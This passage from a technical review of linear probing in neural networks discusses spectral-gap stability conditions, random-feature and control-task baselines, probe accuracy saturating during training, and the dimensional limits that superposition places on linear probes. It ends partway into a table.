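*Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) reports a similar pattern for the best possible classifiers of two Gaussian clusters. Below the transition, unlabelled examples added little to a classifier that also had some labels. Well above it, a classifier with no labels did about as well as one with some. Combining labelled and unlabelled data helped most near the transition. A researcher looking for components in unlabelled data therefore gains little unless there is enough of it to pass the transition.

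The figure of 810 doesn't apply to real activations, because they don't have one strong direction in otherwise uniform noise. But for them too, a guaranteed threshold can be very far from the actual point of failure.

### A sufficient condition and a warning sign

Huang anticipates part of this criticism by calling the condition sufficient but not necessary. In the paper's example, uneven noise along directions irrelevant to the task could leave the subspace stable despite a small gap. Huang recommends using the ratio of e to the gap as an early warning, alongside other evaluations.

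The first point is a fair answer to the comparison of sample sizes, since proofs that cover every case usually require more data than a typical case needs. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derives a similar bound for the spiked model and describes it as uninformative when d is much larger than n. Nadler's finite-sample guarantee is also conservative. When n is no larger than d, it applies only if the signal variance g exceeds (1 + √r)² + r, which is never less than 5. The two clusters have a signal variance of 2.25, so they don't meet this requirement, even though the top component is 87% accurate when n = d.

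With the corrected constant, Huang's condition guarantees that the top-k subspace is roughly right. But the researcher wants an accurate probe, and the example with the dominant topic shows that the condition doesn't guarantee one.

The evidence for using the ratio as a warning sign is weaker. Huang writes that instability is likely when e exceeds the gap. In the two-cluster example, this warning would apply to every sample of fewer than about 6,400 examples, including samples of 2,000 to 6,000, where the top component is at least 80% accurate. For the difference-of-means probe, it would be a false alarm throughout the same range.

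The ratio also doesn't predict the worst failure in the table. Between 1,460 and 4,096 examples, e/gap improves from 2.7 to 1.3 while the unregularised Fisher probe collapses. The smallest sample eigenvalues cause this collapse, which is the best-known kind in linear probes. The spectral condition can't account for it because the gap between the leading eigenvalues contains no information about the smallest ones.

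### Directions that can be recovered only as a group

Sometimes the gap is small because of the choice of k, the number of components kept. Suppose the three largest eigenvalues are 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0. For k = 1 the gap is 0.1, and a small error can rotate the first component almost anywhere within the plane of the first two. For k = 2 the gap is 3.9, and the same data may determine that plane very well. A probe that keeps both components and learns their weights from labels doesn't require them to be estimated separately.

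When several true eigenvalues are similar, a sample principal component may not match any one of the corresponding true directions, but the angle between it and the space they span can still shrink to zero. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) calls this subspace consistency.

Dhor and Chen prove a result of this kind for their layer-to-layer matrix. They allow eigenvalues to form groups that are at most Δ_in wide and at least Δ_out apart, with Δ_out more than twice Δ_in. The error in the space belonging to each group then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the quantity

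Δ_out − 2Δ_in

takes the place of the gap. With the eigenvalues above, it would be 3.9 − 0.2 = 3.7, compared with a gap of 0.1 between the first two directions. (These numbers only illustrate the formula, because Dhor and Chen's matrix is a different object from Γ.)

Recovering a single eigenvector still requires a gap, and for real networks the guarantee can require an impractical number of samples. On GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, Dhor and Chen measured gaps of about 0.001 between neighbouring eigenvalues. With gaps that small, their theorem requires about 10 million samples to guarantee the eigenvalues and about 6.4 × 10¹⁶ to guarantee the individual eigenvectors. The experiments used between 100,000 and a million samples.

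Huang's condition already accounts for this, since it ignores gaps inside the top k, and the objections about labels still apply. It does mean that when the check fails, a researcher should see whether a slightly larger k ends at a wider gap before collecting more data. It also means that an interpretation of "the third principal component" may be unreliable even when a probe built on the first ten is stable.

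Dhor and Chen also found that the directions with the best guarantee were not the most useful ones. They tested how much a language model's preference for the correct name in a sentence depended on particular directions. Removing eight principal components eliminated 60% of the preference, compared with 25% for eight eigenvectors of their layer-to-layer matrix. The experiment showed that the directions of greatest variance mattered to this task, which no calculation of gaps and errors could have shown.

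### Probes that depend on the gap

The spectral gap is most relevant to probes that use only the leading components of the data. These include probes fitted after principal component analysis and methods that treat the top component as the direction of a concept. If the estimated subspace is wrong, such a probe can't recover the lost signal, no matter how many labels it is trained on.

The theory of Njaradi and colleagues separates the part of the problem that the gap addresses from the part it doesn't. Suppose a probe keeps only the top component of an unlabelled sample. The share of the true weight vector's squared length that the probe misses is

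1 − a²c,

where a is the cosine between the true weight vector and the true leading direction, and c is the squared cosine, cos² Θ, from Nadler's formula. More unlabelled data can bring c close to 1, but it cannot change a. With 20,480 unlabelled examples from the two clusters, c is 0.88. There a is 1, so the probe misses only 12%. If the concept lay 60 degrees from the leading direction, a² would be 0.25, and the probe would miss 75% even with unlimited unlabelled data.

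A stable subspace therefore suggests that another sample would give similar components. To find out whether those components contain the concept, the researcher has to compare the compressed probe's held-out accuracy with that of a regularised probe trained on all the activations. If the full probe does much better, most of the signal lies outside the retained components, and increasing k is likely to help more than estimating the same subspace more precisely.

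For probes trained on all the activations, the gap between two leading eigenvalues has no general connection with accuracy, so Huang's check can fail a good probe or pass a poor one.

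## Why high held-out accuracy can say little about the representation

A probe can have enough examples, a stable direction and high accuracy on new data, and still reveal little about what the network learned. One reason is that a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from an untrained network with random weights, if the network produces enough activations.

### Reading answers from random features

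Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to predict the horizontal position of a ball in a drawing from an untrained network's activations. Each activation is an arbitrary nonlinear function of the drawing, and no single one needs to match the position. But the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and a weighted sum of enough arbitrary functions can approximate almost any smooth quantity, much as a sum of enough waves can approximate any smooth curve. The sum approximates the position itself and not just its values on the training examples, so the probe also works on new drawings from the same source.

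Kutluozen and colleagues state this as a proposition about probes. Let ψ_ω(x) be the activation that a feature with random parameters ω produces for the input x. Suppose the target z is a weighted average over all the features that the random draw could produce:

z(x) = E_ω[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)],

where β(ω) is the weight of each feature. A network with d random features contains a sample of d terms from this average. If the probe gives the i-th feature the weight β(ωᵢ)/d, its score is a sample mean, and the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. Here K is the largest absolute value a feature can take, and R² is an upper limit on the mean square of β. For k targets, the total squared error is therefore at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

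d ≥ kK²R²/(εδ).

Halving the permitted error doubles the number of features needed. The proposition assumes that the features are bounded and drawn independently, and that every target can be written as such an average with a finite R. R is small for quantities that change gradually with the input and can be very large for others. Whether a sentence is true, for example, may depend on a single word, so a random network might need far more features than any real layer has. The proposition guarantees only that good weights exist, and a probe trained on too few labelled examples may not find them.

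Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation to see how many features are enough in practice. It had two factors, the coordinates of a random point in a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves turned each point into an input, and a two-layer network turned the input into a representation. They compared untrained networks with networks trained to predict the coordinates through a linear readout. Their forward score is R², the share of the factors' variance that a linear probe predicts on new examples. The untrained networks' score rose with width, and at about 100 units it was close to 1, as it was for the trained networks. Beyond that width, the score no longer distinguished trained networks from untrained ones.

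### Predicting the activations from the factors

The two kinds of network differed in how much of their activity had to do with the coordinates. Kutluozen and colleagues measure this with reverse predictivity, which swaps the probe's input and output. They fit a linear map W from the factors z to the representation f and compute

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²,

where μ is a constant vector. The result is the share of the representation's total variance that the factors explain linearly. If one activation equals the factor and 99 others vary just as much for unrelated reasons, the forward score is 1 and the reverse score is 0.01.

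In the simulation at width 1,024, all the networks had a forward score of 1.00. The reverse score was 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 0.78 for those trained without it, and about 0.2 for untrained ones. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay raises the reverse score because reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights, and penalising those weights pushes the factors into directions with more variance.

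A raw reverse score is hard to interpret because r independent factors can explain at most r directions. Its ceiling is the share of variance in the top r principal components:

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r)/(λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the representation's covariance, from largest to smallest. Dividing the reverse score by C_r gives the share of the ceiling that the factors reach.

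The other measure, spectral concentration, depends on where the factors lie. Rescale each of the top r principal components to unit variance, and average how well the factors predict them:

SC = (1/r) Σᵢ R²(component i from z), for i = 1 to r.

In the two-cluster example, with the class as the only factor, the reverse score is the classes' share of the total variance, about 0.0005. The ceiling is only 0.0008, so the score is 69% of the ceiling, and the spectral concentration is also 0.69. If the topic of the text adds a variance of 10 along an unrelated direction, the share of the ceiling drops to 20% and the spectral concentration to 0, although the best linear probe is still 93.3% accurate. Both measures reflect how prominent a concept is relative to everything else in the representation, which matters little to someone who only wants a working detector.

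Spectral concentration was also less reliable in the simulation. In untrained networks it rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024, while in trained networks it stayed close to 1, so it only partly separated the two when the networks were wide.

### Results for pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then drew 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles, with four people and two animals in each scene, and used the 12 coordinates of their positions as the factors. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the two styles. DINOv3 is an image model trained without labels, and the version used here has 768-dimensional representations.

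| Representation | Forward score | Reverse score | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, pretrained | 0.91 | 0.19 | 31% | 0.26 |
| DINOv3, untrained | 0.66 | 0.02 | 4% | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.93 | 0.33 | 55% | 0.40 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 0.95 | 0.22 | 49% | 0.35 |
| Raw pixels (32 × 32) | 0.995 | 0.17 | 42% | not reported |

The best forward score came from the pixels themselves. A score of 0.91 on DINOv3 is therefore poor evidence that training taught it where objects are, because a linear probe could already read the positions from a shrunken copy of the image. An untrained ResNet-50 also did slightly better than a trained one. (Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their overall counts because its untrained version depends on how one sets its normalisation layers.)

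The reverse measures separate pretrained DINOv3 from its untrained version much more clearly. The same was true of five other transformers, and across all six models the reverse scores were 0.15 to 0.24 higher after training. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, pretrained models reached 28–36% of the ceiling and untrained ones 7–11%. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining adds structure related to the factors, but that most of the variance still comes from other things. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward score than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse score (0.17 against 0.26).

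An untrained network can also get a high reverse score. On 3D Shapes, a set of images of single objects against plain backgrounds, untrained DINOv3 scored 0.67 and pretrained DINOv3 scored 0.11. The object's colour, size and position account for most of the variation between these images (raw pixels score 0.84), so a random network that roughly copies its input also scores well. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat the measures as necessary conditions. A low score rules out a representation dominated by linear copies of the chosen factors, but a network can score high without having learned them.

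Lee and colleagues also warn that a faithful but curved encoding gets a low reverse score. Suppose a representation consisted only of a perfect circle with the seven days of the week spaced evenly around it. If the days were numbered 1 to 7, the reverse score would be 0.33. If each day were described by the sine and cosine of its angle instead, the score would be 1. Another of their examples is the spiral in which several language models arrange numbers when adding. In experiments on standard image collections, changing how the factors were encoded changed which network had the higher reverse score in two of six comparisons.

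### Random tags for words

A probe's high accuracy may also reflect what the probe learned in its own training rather than what the network represents. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how easily a probe can learn an arbitrary task from the same representation. Their main example was labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using representations from ELMo, an early language model.

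In the control task, every distinct word in the vocabulary had a random tag, drawn with about the same frequencies as the real tags. A word kept its tag in every sentence, whatever its role. Because most words in the test text also occur in the training text, a probe can predict the random tags in new sentences, but only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

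| Representation | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 20 points higher on the random ones, so its slight advantage on the real tags may come from its greater capacity. But the linear probe also had a large capacity. Restricting its weight matrix to rank 10 lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 64.0% and reduced its accuracy on the real ones by only 0.2 points. Dropout, the usual way to regularize probes at the time, did not reliably help those with hidden layers.

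The last two rows show how selectivity can help compare representations. The untrained layers, which received ELMo's trained word embeddings as input, came within 0.3 points of layer 2's accuracy, so accuracy alone gives little sign that training those layers helped. But words were harder to identify from layer 2, and Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe on layer 2 must rely more on grammatical information that emerged in training. This inference is plausible but indirect, because the control task measures how well a probe can identify words when it has to, not how much the part-of-speech probe does so.

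### Is memorisation a fault?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to preferring weak probes. They argue that if the aim is to measure how much information a representation contains about a label, the most accurate probe is always the best one. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that contains the answer. They add that the ideal solver for the control task is a lookup table that maps words to tags. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing ones that memorise badly, even though knowing a language involves memorising many words.

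Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their argument. If a network produces a different representation for every sentence, one could in principle recover the sentence from its representation, so the two contain the same information about grammar. A perfect probe would then measure only a fact about English, not about the network. They acknowledge that researchers may really want to know how easy the information is to extract, and that nobody had defined this well.

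That concession is the best defence of simple probes. Someone who trains a linear probe usually wants to know what a linear rule can extract, so the restriction to linear rules is part of the question. Selectivity then helps to show whether the probe could have just memorised a list of words.

Pimentel and colleagues replaced the random tags with a comparison that keeps the real labels. They estimated how much more a representation reveals about the label than the word alone does:

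gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

where I is mutual information, T the label, R the representation and c(R) a version of it with the context removed. For parts of speech, the language model BERT gave a higher estimate than context-free word vectors in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words it did so in all 11, by at most 12%. Some of the part-of-speech gains came out negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so even their powerful probes were falling short of the information available.

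*Probing via Prompting* (2022) suggests that accuracy on random tags depends on the representation as well as the probe. A method that obtains labels by prompting the language model reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the study, although another test in the same paper had indicated the opposite. A pretrained model may make arbitrary associations between words and tags easier to learn, so comparing selectivity across very different methods is risky.

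*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids the subtraction by counting how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. A simple rule takes fewer bits to transmit than a long list of memorised tags. The measure therefore reflects how hard the labels are to learn from the representations, and unlike accuracy, it does not require researchers to tune the probe until it becomes selective.

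### What shuffled labels and untrained networks rule out

Shuffling labels across examples is a different control from Hewitt and Liang's, although people often confuse the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task only as random labels for inputs. If every example gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new examples better than chance, so selectivity is accuracy minus chance accuracy. To reveal memorisation, the random labels must depend on something that recurs in the test data, such as a word.

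Shuffled labels are still useful for catching mistakes in the procedure. Suppose a researcher tests probes on 32 layers with 200 balanced test examples and reports the best accuracy. If the layers' results were independent, that accuracy would average about 57% even with meaningless labels. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels would reveal this inflation but not a shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between the label and the shortcut. For example, shuffled labels could not have shown how much of the accuracy in the experiment by Balp-Straffon and colleagues could be obtained from a description of the prompt alone.

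*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts both controls to probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning into another run will lead to the correct answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so position alone does not explain their performance.

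Another possible explanation for high accuracy is that the input and the architecture are enough by themselves. Comparing with an untrained network of the same architecture can rule this out, but only if each network gets a suitable probe. In the first version of the DINOv3 experiment, all the probes had the same ridge penalty, and the untrained network's forward score was 0.33. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, that score doubled to 0.66, while the pretrained network's rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. More than half of the apparent benefit of pretraining had therefore come from using the same penalty for every probe. The untrained features had far less variance, so the fixed penalty constrained their probe much more.

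If a probe is more accurate on a trained network than on an untrained one, training made the label easier to extract. Training can still have an effect without raising accuracy above this baseline, as in the second layer of ELMo. Random features also improve with width, so the same trained network's advantage shrinks as the untrained network gets wider.

### When accuracy stops changing

Even when a probe passes these controls, its accuracy may not distinguish one trained network from another. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tested checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. For each of 164 elements of the Python language, a linear probe classified whether a word such as "for" was functioning as that element or appeared elsewhere, for example in a comment. Median accuracy rose from 0.653 on the untrained network to 0.998 at the first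 trained checkpoint, after 4.19 billion tokens. It was 0.999 both at 84 billion tokens and at the end of training, after about 2 trillion. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 0.50. The probes had clearly detected something that training produced, but after the first checkpoint their accuracy had almost no room to increase, and AUROC was no more informative.

The margin, a held-out example's signed distance from the probe's boundary, did keep changing. Its median was 3.2 on the untrained network, then 13.8, 16.5 and 14.8 at the three trained checkpoints. The fall between the last two checkpoints occurred for 149 of the 164 elements.

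Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, proposes fragility instead, the amount of noise that makes a trained probe fail. The critical noise is

σ\* = the smallest σ for which accuracy on h + ε falls below 0.6,

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A low σ\* means a fragile encoding. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the measure reflects both the margin and the redundancy of the representation, meaning how many directions carry the concept.

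However, only noise along the weight vector affects a linear probe's output. An example that lies a distance D on the correct side of the boundary stays there with probability Φ(D/σ), so σ\* depends entirely on the distribution of margins, and redundancy raises it only by making the margins larger. In the two-cluster example, accuracy falls to 60% when σ is about 5.8 for the best probe, but at about 2.8 for a probe whose direction is 60 degrees off. A badly fitted probe can therefore make the same representation look fragile. Doubling every activation would double σ\* without making the classes any easier to tell apart.

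This dependence on scale accounted for much of the original finding. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Accuracy was about 94% at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000, compared with 86% for a classifier that used only the words in each sentence. Over the same period the average σ\* fell from 18.3 to 4.7, an apparent change that accuracy did not reflect. But when Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same average size, σ\* rose only from 13.8 to 15.0. Late layers also looked less robust after rescaling, because their activations had been about eight times larger than those of early layers. Reblitz-Richardson recommends rescaling before any comparison between layers.

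One result held up in a weaker form. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of the same checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on repetitive moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on ordinary text without a moral theme. Probe accuracy ended at 74–75% for all three. After correction for scale, σ\* was 1.37 for the model trained on moral statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. Fragility may therefore detect differences that accuracy misses, but the evidence is weak. The 95% interval for the difference between the models trained on moral statements and on stories was 0.01 to 0.91, and only one model was fine-tuned on each corpus.

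An intervention in Wilam gives stronger evidence that a network can change while a probe's accuracy stays at its ceiling. For each element of Python, Wilam selected the 5% of neurons whose activity differed most, relative to their normal variation, between the word's real use and its appearances elsewhere. Wilam then switched these neurons off and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token in places where Python's grammar determines it. Across 16 elements, the median extra loss compared with switching off random neurons was 0.06 nats (a unit of prediction error) at the first trained checkpoint, 0.25 at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end. The estimates are imprecise, and the selected neurons differed between checkpoints. Still, the model's predictions seem to have become much more dependent on the selected neurons while median probe accuracy rose by only 0.001.

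## What happens when concepts outnumber dimensions

A representation can also be too narrow for the concepts in it, and more labelled examples then do not help. A language model deals with far more concepts than the few thousand dimensions in one of its layers. The usual explanation is superposition: each concept has its own direction, and the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the standard model in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. It treats a representation as a weighted sum,

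h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_N a_N,

where N is the number of concepts, aᵢ is the vector for concept i, and zᵢ is its strength in the current input (zero if the concept is absent). Up to d concepts can have perpendicular vectors. With more than d, some vectors must overlap, and a readout of one concept then picks up part of another whenever both are active. This interference does little harm if only a few concepts are active at once.

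### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose three concepts have vectors of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. The inner product of any two is −1/2, so a readout along the first vector gives

a₁·h = z₁ − z₂/2 − z₃/2.

The last two terms are interference. If all three concepts are fully active, the score is 0, the same as for an input with no concepts. The three vectors add up to zero, so no decoder, even a nonlinear one, could tell these two inputs apart.

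If at most two concepts are active at a time, and each is either fully present or absent, a threshold of 1/4 detects the first concept without error, because the score is at least 1/2 when the concept is present and at most 0 when it is absent. The probe can fail if the strengths vary between 0 and 1 and it has to detect whether z₁ exceeds 0.5. An input with strengths (0.6, 0.6, 0) scores 0.3, while one with strengths (0.4, 0, 0) scores 0.4, so the input with the larger z₁ gets the lower score.

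The concepts' strengths can still be recovered from the representation. The three vectors divide the plane into three sectors, and the sector in which a point lies shows which two concepts can be active. Solving two equations then gives their strengths. A decoder has to identify the sector first, which a single weighted sum cannot do.

Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, with two concepts in one dimension, where one concept pushes the activation up and the other pushes it down. A linear decoder recovers at most half of the variance of each concept's strength. A decoder that replaces negative numbers with zero recovers nearly all of it if the concepts are rarely active together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes linear superposition, where a linear decoder is accurate enough, from non-linear superposition, where it is not.

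### How many dimensions linear probes need

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that h is a weighted sum of concept vectors. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can read each concept from h. If the probe for concept i has the weight vector bᵢ, its score is

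bᵢ·h = Σⱼ zⱼ (bᵢ·aⱼ).

A probe's response to its own concept, bᵢ·aᵢ, should be close to 1, and its responses to all other concepts should be close to 0. The concept vectors don't have to be perpendicular to each other. If the vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, the cat probe can still be perpendicular to the happy vector. A probe's weights can therefore point in a different direction from its concept's vector. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the two are almost perpendicular for every concept, although this requires long vectors. So adding a probe's weight vector to a model's activations doesn't necessarily add the concept.

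With more concepts than dimensions, the probes can't all avoid all the other concepts. Let k be the largest number of concepts active at once. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions are needed for linear probes to read every concept to within an error ε, for every combination of up to k concepts with strengths between −1 and 1. Leaving out constants that depend on ε, they proved that

- k² log N dimensions are enough,
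- (k²/log k) log(N/k) dimensions are necessary.

The first result uses random directions. If every pair of vectors overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active concepts produce a total interference of at most ε, even if their contributions all have the same sign. Random vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so making the overlap k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The logarithm is needed because the largest overlap among all the pairs is greater than the typical one.

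The proof of the lower bound puts the responses bᵢ·aⱼ in an N-by-N table. The table's rank is at most d because each entry is a dot product of two d-dimensional vectors, and a table of low rank can't have ones on the diagonal and tiny numbers everywhere else. If d is too small, some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2k other concepts. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input with these k concepts pushes the probe's score too far off. Garg and colleagues extend the bound to concepts that are either present or absent, with a separate threshold for each probe. Applying an increasing function to the score doesn't help, because it leaves the scores in the same order.

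Non-linear recovery needs only about k log(N/k) dimensions. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing signals from few measurements. One method searches for the concept strengths that reproduce h exactly and have the smallest total absolute value. It solves for all the concepts together, so it can account for each active concept's contribution to the activations. A linear probe uses the same weights for every input, so it cannot adjust them to the concepts that are active.

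### A million concepts, 100 active at once

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once, and gets about 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A common layer width of 4,096 is well above the first figure but far below the second.

Both figures come from setting the unknown constants to 1. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, non-linear recovery began to work at about twice as many dimensions as the formula gives, which would be about 1,840 here. The linear figure is less certain because Garg and colleagues proved their lower bound only for errors ε above √5 × k^1.5/√N. That threshold is 2.2 here, which is more than the largest possible strength of a concept.

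A cruder calculation does cover this case and shows where the square comes from. Scale the table of responses so that its diagonal entries are 1, and require every present-or-absent verdict to be correct. In each row, the k largest positive responses must then add up to less than 1, and so must the sizes of the k − 1 largest negative ones. Apart from a few exceptions, no response can exceed 1/(k − 1), so the squared entries of a row add up to at most 2 + N/(k − 1)². For any table of rank d, the square of the diagonal's sum is at most d times the sum of all the squared entries. Hence

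d ≥ N/(2 + N/(k − 1)²).

As N grows, the right-hand side approaches (k − 1)². For a million concepts with 100 active, it is about 9,600, so 4,096 dimensions are too few for linear probes to be right about every concept in every combination. The real requirement could be much higher than 20,000 dimensions. A similar calculation for randomly chosen directions gives a requirement of more than 600,000.

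### Familiar concepts in new combinations

Researchers can't train a probe on every combination of concepts, and a probe that is perfectly accurate on the combinations it was trained on can fail on others. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show this with three concepts in two dimensions. The training inputs contain concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, the test inputs contain concepts 1 and 3, and the label is whether z₁ exceeds 0.5. Unlike a change of style or topic, the new combination introduces no concepts that were absent from training.

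In the 120-degree example, a weight vector w that is perpendicular to a₂, with w·a₁ = 1, makes no mistakes on the training pairs. Its score is exactly z₁ when concepts 1 and 2 are active, and never positive when concepts 2 and 3 are. But the three vectors add up to zero, so w·a₃ must be −1. On the new pair, the score is z₁ − z₃, and the probe gives a positive verdict only if z₁ exceeds z₃ by more than 0.5. If both strengths are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the probe misses three quarters of the positive examples, and its accuracy is 62.5%. (Barin-Pacela and colleagues make a₁ twice as long as the other vectors, which halves the interference. Their formula then gives 75%.)

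Training on all three pairs would recover most of the lost accuracy. A probe along a₁ with a threshold of 1/4 is right 87.5% of the time on both pairs that include concept 1. A linear probe can't recover the rest because the correct boundary has a corner.

The larger simulations used between 50 and 10,000 concepts, mixed at random into fewer dimensions. The label again indicated whether the first concept's strength exceeded 0.5. In the training data, whenever the first concept was active, the other active concepts came from the first half of the list. In the test data, the first concept was always active, and the other active concepts came from the second half.

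Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared a linear probe with sparse coding, which searches separately on each input for a short list of active concepts that reproduces the activations. They trained a logistic classifier on the recovered concept strengths. Given the true concept vectors, this method was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. When it had to learn the vectors from unlabelled data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for the linear probe. In a setting with 100 concepts, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, it reached 88% and the probe 68% once there were at least 1,000 training examples. With thousands of concepts, the method failed to learn the vectors and was less accurate than the probe.

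The design also changed how often the first concept was active, so a badly placed threshold may explain part of the probe's drop in accuracy. The classifier trained on the correctly recovered strengths did well despite the same change, so the task was still possible.

Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to find concepts in language models, did not solve the problem. These small networks estimate the strengths of all the concepts in one step instead of running a new search for each input. Classifiers trained on their output were not consistently better than linear probes. Replacing the one-step estimate with a full search hardly helped, because most of the autoencoders had learned the wrong concept vectors.

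The results on real language models are much closer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the methods on eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of product reviews. On the 512-dimensional representations of Pythia-70M, sparse coding averaged 92.38% and linear probes 92.21%. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, the averages were 95.79% and 95.62%. But the test texts contained no deliberately new combinations of concepts, because no public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations. These experiments show that sparse coding is practical on real activations, but only simulations have demonstrated the failure on new combinations.

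### Changing the width of real models

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) trained probes to distinguish prompts describing positive emotions from prompts describing negative ones, then tested them on emotions left out of training. Accuracy was clearly higher for models with more than about 2,000 dimensions than for narrower ones, and Teo and colleagues concluded that abstract concepts need a large enough activation space.

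The experiment can't isolate the effect of width, because the models also differed in family, size and training. Teo and colleagues also plotted each model's top two principal components, and the two kinds of emotion formed separate clusters only in models with more than 3,000 dimensions. A probe can use directions that such a plot leaves out, so the probe results don't have to agree with the plots.

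In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) varied the width more cleanly. They trained five models, called students, to imitate the outputs of Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions. The students had the same number of layers as the original but widths of 128, 256, 512, 768 and 1,024. A sparse autoencoder had found about 28,700 features in a middle layer of the original model, with about 218 active at a time. Using the formula for non-linear recovery, k log(N/k), with the constant set to 1, Sarkar and Deka predicted that a student would need 1,065 dimensions to keep all the features.

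By the same formula, a student with 128 dimensions has room for only 3,446 features and must lose 88% of them. Yet linear probes could still read all six concepts that Sarkar and Deka tested:

| Concept | Original, 1,024 dimensions | Student, 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a question? | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Is it in French? | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Does it contain code? | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| Is it about sports? | 96.5% | 94.1% |
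| Is it a legal text? | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Is it a medical text? | 97.6% | 97.1% |

The mean absolute change was 1.27 percentage points. Each test set had about 800 texts, which gives a standard error of 0.6 points at 97% accuracy and 1.5 points at 75%, so several of the changes could be due to chance. The narrow student's probes also had 25 training examples per dimension instead of about three, which may have hidden a small loss.

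### Why common concepts stay readable

The lower bound applies to a set of probes, one for every concept. It doesn't limit the probe for any single concept, because a network could reserve a whole dimension for that concept. If training gives the most useful concepts the least crowded directions, their probes can stay accurate while thousands of minor concepts become unreadable.

The bound also requires the probes to work on the worst possible combination of concepts. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers a typical case instead, with random concept vectors and one fixed set of k active concepts. Interference from different concepts then partly cancels, so its typical size grows like √k instead of k. Without other noise, all N readouts are within ε of the true strengths with probability at least 1 − δ if

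d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ).

The required number of dimensions now grows in proportion to k. For a million concepts with k = 100 active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, it is about 14,000. That still exceeds 4,096, because the guarantee covers all million readouts at once.

A single probe needs far fewer dimensions. In Vompa's setting, interference from k fully active concepts behaves like Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/d), and the score is 1 higher when the probe's own concept is present. This amounts to two clusters with a class separation of √(d/k), so the probe's accuracy on balanced examples is about

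Φ(½√(d/k)).

The table applies this formula to a million concepts, 100 of them active. The last column gives the expected number of absent concepts that a full set of probes would wrongly report as present for one input.

| Dimensions | Accuracy of one probe | Concepts wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
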